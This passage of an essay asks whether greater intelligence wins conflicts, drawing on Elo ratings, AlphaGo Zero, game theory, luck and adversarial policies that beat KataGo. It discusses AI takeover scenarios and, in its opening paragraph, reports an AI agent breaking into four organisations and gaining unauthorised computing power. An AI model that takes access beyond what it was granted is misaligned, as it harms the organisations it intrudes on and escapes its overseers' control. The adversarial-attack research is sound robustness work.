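The result-based reading defines capability as the power to get results, so it rules out a highly capable system with little power. If capability and power are defined separately, whether one leads to the other is a factual question, and the answer will vary from case to case. Sometimes people grant a system power, and sometimes a system can take it. The OpenAI agent that broke into four organizations in 2026 gained computing power that nobody had granted it. Access limits therefore contain a system only to the extent that it can't get past them.

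Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined, particularly between species, and can't be measured on a single scale. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It's hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot air balloon has a negative size if we go by weight, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. In the same way, Alexander says, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and no one could make good predictions about Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

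Alexander is right that a comparison can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones. This supports step 2, since it lets us say that some future system is more intelligent than people without an exact scale. It gives much less support to step 4, because to predict the outcome of a contest we would have to know what the two sides were competing at and what each had to work with. Mozart's intelligence would help us predict that he would write a better opera than a tree shrew, but the shrew would probably outlast him if both had to live on insects in a forest. Alexander doubts that much depends on this part of the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dangerously capable systems are worth discussing, whatever they are called.

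Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. This claim is itself nearly true by definition, as oliviahelens objects, because every improvement in AI also improves the team of a person and an AI. In the parody, the equivalent claim would be that a person standing on top of a train is larger than the train. The claim also assumes that the AI is helping. In a contest against an AI system, people can get help only from other systems, which may be weaker or may not be on their side. Even when a system does help, the person may have nothing to do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human on such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

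Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to resemble chess in this respect. In forecasting elections, for example, they think that chance limits how well anyone can do, that people are already close to the limit, and that AI therefore won't do meaningfully better than trained forecasters. Alexander agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason for it to lie at the human level. According to oliviahelens, language models had overtaken the median member of the public by May 2026, and one projection had them matching the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though a clear lead over those forecasters would refute it.

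### A higher score and a lost contest

The result-based reading makes the more intelligent side's victory true by definition, and therefore uninformative, only if "results" means the result of the contest in question. Legg and Hutter's measure covers many environments at once, which is why Deep Blue scores below a basic learning program that it would beat at chess. The lower-scoring agent can win even when a contest between the two agents is one of the environments measured.

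In a simple hypothetical example, there are only three environments, and the third is a contest between agents A and B. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0, so an agent's expected reward there is its chance of winning.

| | First environment (weight 1/2) | Second environment (weight 1/4) | Contest between A and B (weight 1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.675 |
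| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

A's total is 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.675, and B's is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.55. A is more intelligent by this measure, yet B wins four contests out of five. Even if B won every contest, A would still rank higher, with 0.65 to B's 0.575, because the contest carries too little weight to offset A's lead elsewhere.

With Legg and Hutter's actual weights, the contests that people worry about would count for far less than 1/8, because an environment that contains a human opponent presumably takes a very long program to describe. If that program were even 1,000 bits long, the weight would be 1 divided by a 302-digit number, so an agent could lose to people every time and its score would hardly change.

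A defender could say that A and B are artificial, and that real agents that do well in many environments usually do so because they reason and learn well, which should help them in a contest too. That is plausible, but the definition doesn't include this claim about which abilities occur together in real agents. The intelligence score could also give the contest all the weight. The agent with the higher score would then be the likelier winner by definition, but "more intelligent" would just mean "better at this contest", and we would have to know which agent was better at it before we could say which was more intelligent.

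### When intelligence explains a victory

If "intelligence" only meant having won, it would also be useless for explaining why one side won. XiXiDu's *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses people of using the word this way. It replaces "intelligence" with "magic" in the sentence "The AI will use its superior intelligence to take over the world", and argues that the new sentence is exactly as informative as the old one, since neither gives any idea of how the AI would do it.

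A commenter called Yvain replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". If we say that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we rule out other explanations, such as a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Similarly, if we say that Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, won battles because he was intelligent, we rule out overwhelming numbers, better weapons and luck. The word "fast" is informative even though we could go on to explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles.

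It is informative because we can time the cheetah when it isn't racing. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess. He can't predict any single move Garry Kasparov will make against a weaker grandmaster, but he does predict that Kasparov will win, and a loss would count against that belief. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't tell which way the friend driving will turn at the next corner but can be confident of reaching the airport. That confidence isn't circular, because it comes from what the friend has done before and wants to do now. Even the psychologist Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure is less empty than it sounds, because, as Legg and Hutter note, test scores predict how people will later do in their studies.

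Luck is harder to rule out. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and concludes that he is a genius. One in sixteen generals of average skill would have the same record. Yvain answered that, if skill and luck were equally likely explanations to begin with, there was about a 93% chance that the general was skilled.

That figure depends heavily on how common skilled generals are. Let *s* be the share of generals who are skilled and *w* the chance that a skilled general wins an even battle. After four wins,

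Chance that the general is skilled = *s* × *w*⁴ / (*s* × *w*⁴ + (1 − *s*) × (1/2)⁴)

If half of all generals are skilled and skilled generals never lose, the probability that the general is skilled is 94%, close to Yvain's estimate. If only one general in twenty is skilled, it falls to 46%. If skilled generals also win just 80% of even battles, it falls to 26%, so the general was probably lucky. Four more wins would raise it to 69%. The skeptical commenter compared the problem to investment companies that start many funds, quietly close the ones that do badly, and advertise the record of the survivors.

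Yvain suggested looking for other evidence: whether fellow generals admired the tactics, whether the general was also good at chess and wargames, and what grades he got at West Point, the US military academy. The skeptic doubted that some of this would help, because generals and chess players need largely different knowledge. Yvain answered that a dog would be terrible at chess, mathematics and cooking as well as at being a general, and could not learn strategy by having Clausewitz's *On War* read to it. Yvain expected the advantages of intelligence to continue above an IQ of 100.

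They were talking about gaps of very different sizes. An animal that can't follow a sentence will fail at nearly everything people do, so the choice of test matters little. Two competent generals differ much less, and the one who is better at one activity could easily be worse at another. The skeptic also noted that most studies linking IQ to success in life rely on people near the middle of the range, where most people are, so it is risky to extend the trend to minds far above anyone studied.

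Earlier measurements therefore predict a contest to the extent that they resemble it. Kasparov's record is an excellent guide to his next chess game because the rules, the pieces and the kind of opponent are the same. It would be a worse guide if he had to start without a queen, and a poor one if the contest were an election. For an AI system, a record of breaking into well-defended networks is good evidence that it could break into another. It is weaker evidence that the system could keep control of the network once the owners had noticed and could unplug the machines, and almost no evidence about whether it could win over a parliament. There is no record of conflict between a superintelligence and humanity, so predictions about one have to combine evidence from contests that each resemble it only in part.

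Combining that evidence requires knowing how skill interacts with the other causes of winning. Measuring the gap in ability and showing that the abler side does better when everything else is equal isn't enough, because other things are unequal in most conflicts. General Lee's intelligence might have been worth an extra thousand soldiers, or it might have doubled the effect of every soldier he had. If it was worth a fixed number of soldiers, a large enough enemy would make it irrelevant. If it multiplied the effect of his army, it would still matter against a large enemy, but it would be useless without an army.

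There may also be a limit to what skill can achieve. Checkers is a draw if both players play perfectly, so no advantage in intelligence is large enough to beat a perfect player. The skeptic on LessWrong pointed out that a person who could look up the perfect moves would draw even against a superintelligence.

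## How a gap in skill becomes a win rate

People have measured the value of skill most carefully in games, where players start level and play thousands of times under the same rules, with every result recorded. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the standard way to calculate players' strength from these results. After each game, the winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other.

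### The Elo formula

If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, then for each game the stronger player has an

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.75 could mean that the player wins three-quarters of the games and loses the rest, or wins half and draws the rest. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), which is about 1/1.56, or 0.64.

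| Rating lead | Expected score | Lottery tickets for each one the weaker player holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 |

The last column comes from picturing the formula as a lottery, an idea that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds some tickets, and a single random draw decides the game. Every additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's tickets by ten. A player with ten tickets against an opponent's one has a 10 in 11 chance of winning, which is the 0.91 in the table.

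The first 400 points of a rating lead raise the expected score from 0.50 to 0.91, and the next 400 add only 0.08, so no lead makes victory certain. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Magnus Carlsen's 2882 as the highest human chess rating ever and puts the best programs above 3600. By the formula, Carlsen could expect one or two points from a hundred games against such a program. This estimate is rough because the programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

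The formula works only if a single number can describe each player's skill, so that leads add up. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 ahead of C, then A must be 200 ahead of C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that this can fail even when the players have a clear order from best to worst. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. From the first two figures, the formula predicts that A will beat C only 57% of the time, so no three ratings can fit all three results.

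The formula works even less well for rock-paper-scissors. If one program always played rock, another always played paper and a third always played scissors, all three would get the same rating in a tournament. The formula would predict an even match between any two of them, but one of the two would win every round. So a program can have a high rating and still lose every game to one particular opponent, as some superhuman Go programs have done.

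### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion. In March 2016 a stronger version played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul, and won by four games to one. The result astonished Go players, but five games are too few to measure a gap in skill well. If two players are equal, a given one of them will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. The doubt disappeared in January 2017, when a later version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against the strongest professionals and won them all.

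These versions had learned partly from games between people. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, announced a program that started with only the rules, played random moves at first, and improved by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the full account in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, they matched it against the version that had beaten Lee, with the same two hours of thinking time as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on 4 of Google's specialized AI chips and its opponent ran on 48, so its advantage came from better methods, not more hardware during the match.

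The team then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, during which it played 29 million games against itself. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. Its 327-point lead over Master implies an expected score of 0.87, and it won 89 of the 100 games they played.

A perfect score is harder to convert into a rating. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games, and will win 100 in a row about once in twenty attempts. The 100–0 result is therefore good evidence for a lead of about 600 points or more, but it sets no upper limit.

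### How such a program picks a move

AlphaGo Zero combines quick judgment with a slower search. The judgment comes from a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal settings. For each position, the network estimates who will win and gives every possible move a probability that indicates how promising it looks.

The search tests these first impressions. Each trial starts from the current position and follows a path of moves and replies until it reaches a position that the program has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every move on the path. At each step, the trial follows the move with the highest value of

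*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

- *Q* is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
- *P* is the probability that the network first gave the move.
- *N* is the number of trials that have passed through the position, and *n* is the number that went on to this move.
- *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used 1.5 for a chess program of the same type.

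Suppose that 100 trials have passed through a position. The network gave one move a probability of 0.6, and 90 trials followed it, with an average result of 0.3. It gave another move a probability of 0.2, and 9 trials followed that one, with an average of 0.2. The first move scores 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.40. The second scores 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/10, or 0.50, so the next trial follows the second move. Its average is slightly lower, but the program has hardly examined it. A search can discover in this way that winning a pawn allows a dangerous reply and that a quieter move is better.

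In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 trials for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and favored the moves it had tried most often. It then adjusted the network to bring its initial move probabilities closer to the search results and its predictions of the winner closer to the games' outcomes. The better network improved the next search, and the cycle repeated.

Search accounts for a large part of the program's strength. When Silver and colleagues had the network play its top move without searching, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the rating of the version that beat Fan Hui. The network was the same in both cases, so the 2,130-point difference came from search.

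### Strength and computing power

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computing power improves play in Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, which extends AlphaGo Zero's method to other games. He saved each program at several stages of training, which gave 2,800 players. Each pair of players on the same board size played 1,024 games, and the best players also faced a program that plays perfectly on boards this small.

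With very little computing power, the programs did no better than random play. Beyond a certain point, every tenfold increase in the computing power spent on training added about 500 Elo points, until the programs played perfectly. In this range, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two games in three. Jones points out that a simple lottery would give the same result. If each player draws one random number for each unit of computing power, and the highest number wins, a player with twice the power wins exactly two times in three. Jones treats this as a coincidence until someone finds the same pattern in other games.

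In this range, the win rate depends on the ratio between the two sides. Going from one machine to two helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a large side has to add more machines than a small one to get the same improvement. Neumann and Gros found the same kind of relationship for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), and Fogelson and colleagues cite similar results for the history of chess and Go programs.

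A program can also use more computing power during the game. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. Braun trained a small chess program for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips, then tested it with different amounts of search against Stockfish 13.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Expected score against the row above |
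|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 0.69 |

The last two tenfold increases helped much less than the earlier ones. This may be partly because Braun ran up to 16 trials at once in the longest searches, and those trials couldn't use each other's results. It is probably also partly because strong chess players often draw. The version without search drew 24 of its 100 games against the opponent closest to its own level, and the version with the most search drew 56.

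Even where strength keeps growing, the win rate against a given opponent can't go above 100%. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A supercomputer therefore has almost no advantage over a phone in beating people at chess, although it would easily beat the phone. Extra intelligence helps little against an opponent who already loses nearly every time, but it helps a lot against a close rival. It helps most when the winner takes the whole prize, as when a government gives a contract to the single best-performing system. If people rely on their own AI systems to protect their resources, the most important gap may be between those systems and the attacker's.

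### Predicting the winner without the moves

Anyone who knew the ratings could have predicted who would win these matches, even though nobody watching could have predicted where AlphaGo Zero would place its next stone. Yudkowsky's passenger likewise expects to reach the airport without knowing which turns the driver will take. According to *Belief in Intelligence*, the passenger is confident because the driver wants to get there, plans well enough to do so, and knows the city.

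*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting an opponent's moves from predicting who will win. You play chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. You then play "RandomBlue", an imaginary program that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

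Knowing that an opponent is skilled and wants to win gives us information about the result that no list of probable moves contains. This is a sound reason to take a superintelligence seriously even if we can't describe how it would beat us. No weaker player could give the exact plan in advance, because anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky notes that the passenger can predict arriving at the airport without knowing where the trip begins. But besides the driver's skill, that prediction depends on every neighborhood having a road to the airport and on there being enough time to drive it. If the flight leaves in ten minutes and the airport is an hour away, the passenger should expect to miss it, however good the driver is. Similarly, we can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner because the usual starting position gives a good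 player many ways to win. To make the same prediction about a conflict over resources, we would have to know whether the more skilled side has a way to win from where it starts.

### Limits that the game sets

In some games, such as checkers, a perfect player can't be beaten. Most people can learn in an afternoon how to get at least a draw in tic-tac-toe. Heninger and Johnson's *The Power of Intelligence* gives two reasons why a superintelligence might do hardly better than a person at some task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like forecasting the weather a month ahead.

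Bigger games leave more room for differences in skill. In Hex, Jones found that the distance between random play and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo points each time the board got one row larger. No player's lead can exceed that distance. Chess also leaves a lot of room, but draws keep the weaker side's score up. According to *Truth From Zero* (2017), AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 0.64, which is equivalent to a lead of only 100 Elo points.

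The neuroscientist Erik Hoel emphasizes the starting position. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines a system a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve. Hoel, an unpracticed chess player, would still expect to beat it easily if it had only a king and pawns. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks great human players would probably win consistently if the system started 30 seconds late. In a game called "Conquer the World", a single agent has to overcome every nation on earth. Hoel argues that no strategy wins this game reliably, because the other side starts with practically the whole map.

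The chess example is convincing, but the 30 seconds are a guess. The third example assumes that the system would begin alone and with almost nothing, which critics reject. One of Hoel's readers replied that people are more likely to give AI systems control by letting them make more and more decisions. This reply accepts that the starting position matters but disputes what an AI system's would be. Hoel also claims that an agent unable to forecast next week's weather couldn't conquer the world. Another reader objected that a plan needn't depend on predicting the weather if it works in any weather. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that such a plan exists.

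### Random play and Ben-Porath's theorem

A weaker player can sometimes remove the advantage of skill by playing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, if you roll a die to choose among the three moves with equal probability, then on average you win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, whatever your opponent does. Even a superintelligence could not beat you on average, because your moves have no pattern for it to find.

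People are bad at being random without a die, and a simple machine can't be random forever. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991, published in 1993), the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath asked how much larger than its opponent a machine would have to be to exploit this. In his model, two machines play the same zero-sum game over and over. Each machine is a finite automaton, which means it has a fixed number of internal states, and that number is its size. Its current state determines its move, and the state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. Each side chooses its machine before play begins, and may choose at random.

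Let the smaller machine have *n* states and the larger one *Q*(*n*). The value of a game is the average result that each side can guarantee by choosing well. Ben-Porath proved that

if ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* → 0 as *n* grows, then the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round.

A machine with *n*² or even *n*¹⁰⁰ states can do hardly better against one with *n* states than the value of a single round, once *n* is large enough. In matching pennies, the guessing game that Hibbard used, that value is an even split, so the larger machine barely does better than break even. To gain a lasting advantage, it needs exponentially more states than its opponent.

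The smaller side's defense is to flip a coin *n* times in advance and build a machine that repeats the resulting sequence. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences, and the larger machine has to work out which one it faces. Its only memory of the sequence is its current state. If the smaller machine has 10,000 states and the larger one has 100 million, the larger one's state can hold less than 27 coin flips' worth of information about a loop of 10,000 flips, which is nearly useless for predicting the rest.

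Ben-Porath's proof considers one pass through the loop. The larger machine has to choose each move before it sees the next coin flip, so for any given starting state, the share of sequences against which it would do better than average by some margin ε shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The machine may have used earlier passes to reach a favorable state, but it has only *Q*(*n*) states. The share of sequences against which it would do that well from at least one of them is therefore at most *Q*(*n*) times as large, which is still close to zero unless *Q*(*n*) itself grows exponentially.

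If it does, the protection disappears. Ben-Porath also showed that a large enough machine can identify its opponent and from then on play as if it saw every move in advance. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) found that the threshold for matching pennies is close to 2ᵏ states against an opponent with *k* states. Hibbard's predictors are consistent with this, because the number of rules they must check grows faster than exponentially with the evader's size.

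The theorem applies to contests of hiding and guessing, such as deciding which trucks to inspect or which route a patrol should take. It doesn't help in chess, where a player who moves at random loses quickly. It guarantees the weaker side only the value of a single round, which may be poor if the game favors the opponent. It also assumes that the stronger side can't see the coin flips, though in real life that side might find a way to see them.

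### Luck

In games of chance, luck limits the advantage of the more skilled player, even if neither side tries to limit it. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports an estimate that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided 75% of the games. In that version of chess, a player rated 800 Elo points higher would average 0.99 points per game in the quarter of games decided by play and 0.50 in the rest, for an overall average of 0.62.

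The more games two players play, the more likely the better one is to be ahead. The same work finds that a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has a 75% chance of being ahead after about a hundred games, which corresponds to winning roughly 54% of individual games. After a thousand games, the chance of being ahead would exceed 99%. Separating skill from luck can take even more games. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks language models at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, used about 31,000 games of Werewolf to account for the luck of which role each model drew.

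A small edge is therefore very valuable to someone who can play many times and survive the losses, as a casino does, but much less valuable in a conflict that happens once. If two countries fight a single war and chance matters as much as in one game of poker, the better strategist has only slightly better than even odds of winning.

### What Go has that most conflicts lack

Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Go is unusual in at least five ways that matter here. For comparison, suppose a city and a data center company both want water from the same river.

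- Go players start level. The board is empty, and the player who moves second gets extra points as compensation. The city may start with the dam, the pipes and a legal right to the water that is a century old.
- The rules of Go stay the same throughout the game. A legislature can rewrite the water law while the case is in court, and both sides can lobby for changes.
- Both Go players see the whole board. The company may not know how much water the city holds in reserve, or what the mayor would settle for.
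- A game of Go has one winner. The city and the company could share the river, or spend more on lawyers than the water is worth.
- A Go program can practice as much as it likes. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, while the company will fight this dispute once, and a simulation of it would be only as good as the company's knowledge of the people involved.

These differences don't all favor the weaker side, and AI has overcome some of them. Noam Brown complained in 2018 that most AI researchers were neglecting hidden information, which is part of most real-world strategic interactions. A year later, a program he helped build beat elite professionals at six-player poker. Rules that can change also give a clever side more options, since it may think of a move that nobody has thought to forbid.

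Some conflicts are more like Go than the one over the river is. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can install a copy, read all its code and attack it millions of times in private before trying the real target. A lead in skill should matter much more there than in a dispute that depends on a judge, a mayor and the next election.

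## Why superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents

Anyone can download KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, so an attacker can copy it and test it in private. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program against a copy of KataGo, solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games, at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human, but it plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Researchers call this an adversarial policy, a way of playing that exploits one opponent's weaknesses and may not work against others.

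### How the attacker learned

KataGo learns by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo Zero, searches ahead by running trials from the current position. Wang and colleagues used a copy whose network no longer changed. The attacker could not see the network's internal settings, but it could submit any position and see which moves the network favored.

The attacker started by playing at random. It trained on games against KataGo but learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers first matched it against an early, weak version of KataGo so that it had a chance of winning. Once it won more than half its games, they moved it to a stronger version. After it reached the strongest one, they let KataGo run more and more trials per move, up to 131,072.

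The first attacker the researchers trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the computer rules in use, that territory then earned KataGo no points. KataGo had trained under those rules, and the researchers had switched off its settings for human play. This is evidence against some people's suspicion that it was following the human custom of agreeing to remove such stones. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

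Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, and the new attacker exploited a much more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the corrected version when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 trials per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 trials per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million trials per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

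Training this attacker took about a million games and just under 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, which had played 57 million games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against the corrected KataGo.

### The loop that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

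The attacker first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker gradually leads KataGo to join the surrounding stones into a closed loop. Meanwhile, the attacker places more stones around the outside. The loop now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save the loop.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, analyzed one such game for the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. The attacker started its small group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It lost by 83.5 points. In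 another game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell from 91% to below 1% between two of its turns, rose above 99%, and swung three more times before the attacker captured the loop.

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a 2023 forum discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network mostly passes information between neighboring points. If the count from the east is three liberties and a stone has one of its own, the network can pass a count of four to the west, and so on along the group. This gives the right total for a group with ends, but around a loop the count can return to where it started and include the same liberties again. A loop with five liberties might then be counted as having ten or fifteen, and a group with fifteen doesn't need urgent defense.

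Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. In support, Wu edited many of the misjudged positions to break the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the error went away. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule of thumb that fails on loops. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a loop can survive with two eyes that both look false, which players call a two-headed dragon. This shape also confuses people at first, though they usually understand it after a few examples.

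### Why self-play left the gap

Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. A counting method that fails only on these loops works in nearly every game, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated one. Self-play makes the problem worse. If KataGo builds a vulnerable loop while playing itself, the opponent has the same blind spot and may not attack it. The mistake then goes unpunished, and the network learns nothing from it.

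In theory, idealized self-play arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only a tiny part of the possible games, and two copies of the same program tend to stay within the part they already play well.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't depend on passing information from neighbor to neighbor. The program won two of three games against professionals, but an attacker using a loop beat it 78% of the time. Even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games when the new program used less search. So Wu's message-passing account can't be the whole explanation. The shortage of loops in training remains a likely cause, since both programs learned by self-play.

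### A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A

Wang and colleagues showed that "beats" is not transitive in Go. As in rock-paper-scissors, A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs who play ordinary Go, and such amateurs can beat the attacker. The project's *Human games* page includes a win over the attacker by Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go. The attacker was at some disadvantage in that match because it predicted Wang's moves as if Wang were KataGo.

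No set of ratings can fit these three results, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, and the results form a cycle. Under the Elo formula, winning 97.3% of games implies a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at about 4,500 with only 512 trials per move, more than 600 points above the best human. The attacker's results against KataGo would therefore give it a rating above 5,100, even though it lost to a novice.

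Earlier research had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make such circles rare among strong programs. But one of the three players in this circle was the strongest program available to the public.

A rating summarizes average performance, which depends on which opponents a player meets. Let *w*(*o*) be the chance of beating opponent *o*, and *q*(*o*) the share of games played against that opponent. Then

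Average performance = Σ *q*(*o*) × *w*(*o*)

Worst-case performance = the smallest *w*(*o*) among all possible opponents

Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents equally often. It beats 999 of them 99% of the time and the last one 3% of the time. Its average win rate is 98.9%, almost the same as the 99% it would have without the last opponent. But its worst-case win rate is 3% or lower, since someone may find a better attack.

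KataGo's average performance is a good predictor of how it will do against people who log on to a Go server for a game, but not against an opponent who has studied KataGo and can choose how to play. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who helped lead both studies, now prefers the term "typically superhuman".

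### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing these loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The attacker they had already seen then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, even when KataGo ran only 32 trials per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version running 4,096 trials per move, still by capturing loops.

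Tseng and colleagues then tested three defenses. One was the vision transformer, and another was the KataGo developers' own method, after more than twice as much of this training. For the third, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The table shows how attackers that used loops did against each version.

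| Program attacked | Defense | Trials per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some self-play games start from loops | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
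| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse defense. More search usually helped the defender. The attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 trials, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Tseng and colleagues found that after each round of this kind of training, KataGo could usually still beat all the earlier attackers, whose games remained in its training data, but lost to new variants that a human would find no harder to handle. The variants differed in the size and place of the loop and in the shape of the group inside it. A commenter in the 2023 forum discussion had suggested that the training might instead go around in circles, with KataGo learning to guard against loops in the top left corner, then forgetting how while learning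 to guard against them in the top right.

They also trained a fresh attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power used for the final defended KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 trials per move but only 4% at 4,096 trials, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection.

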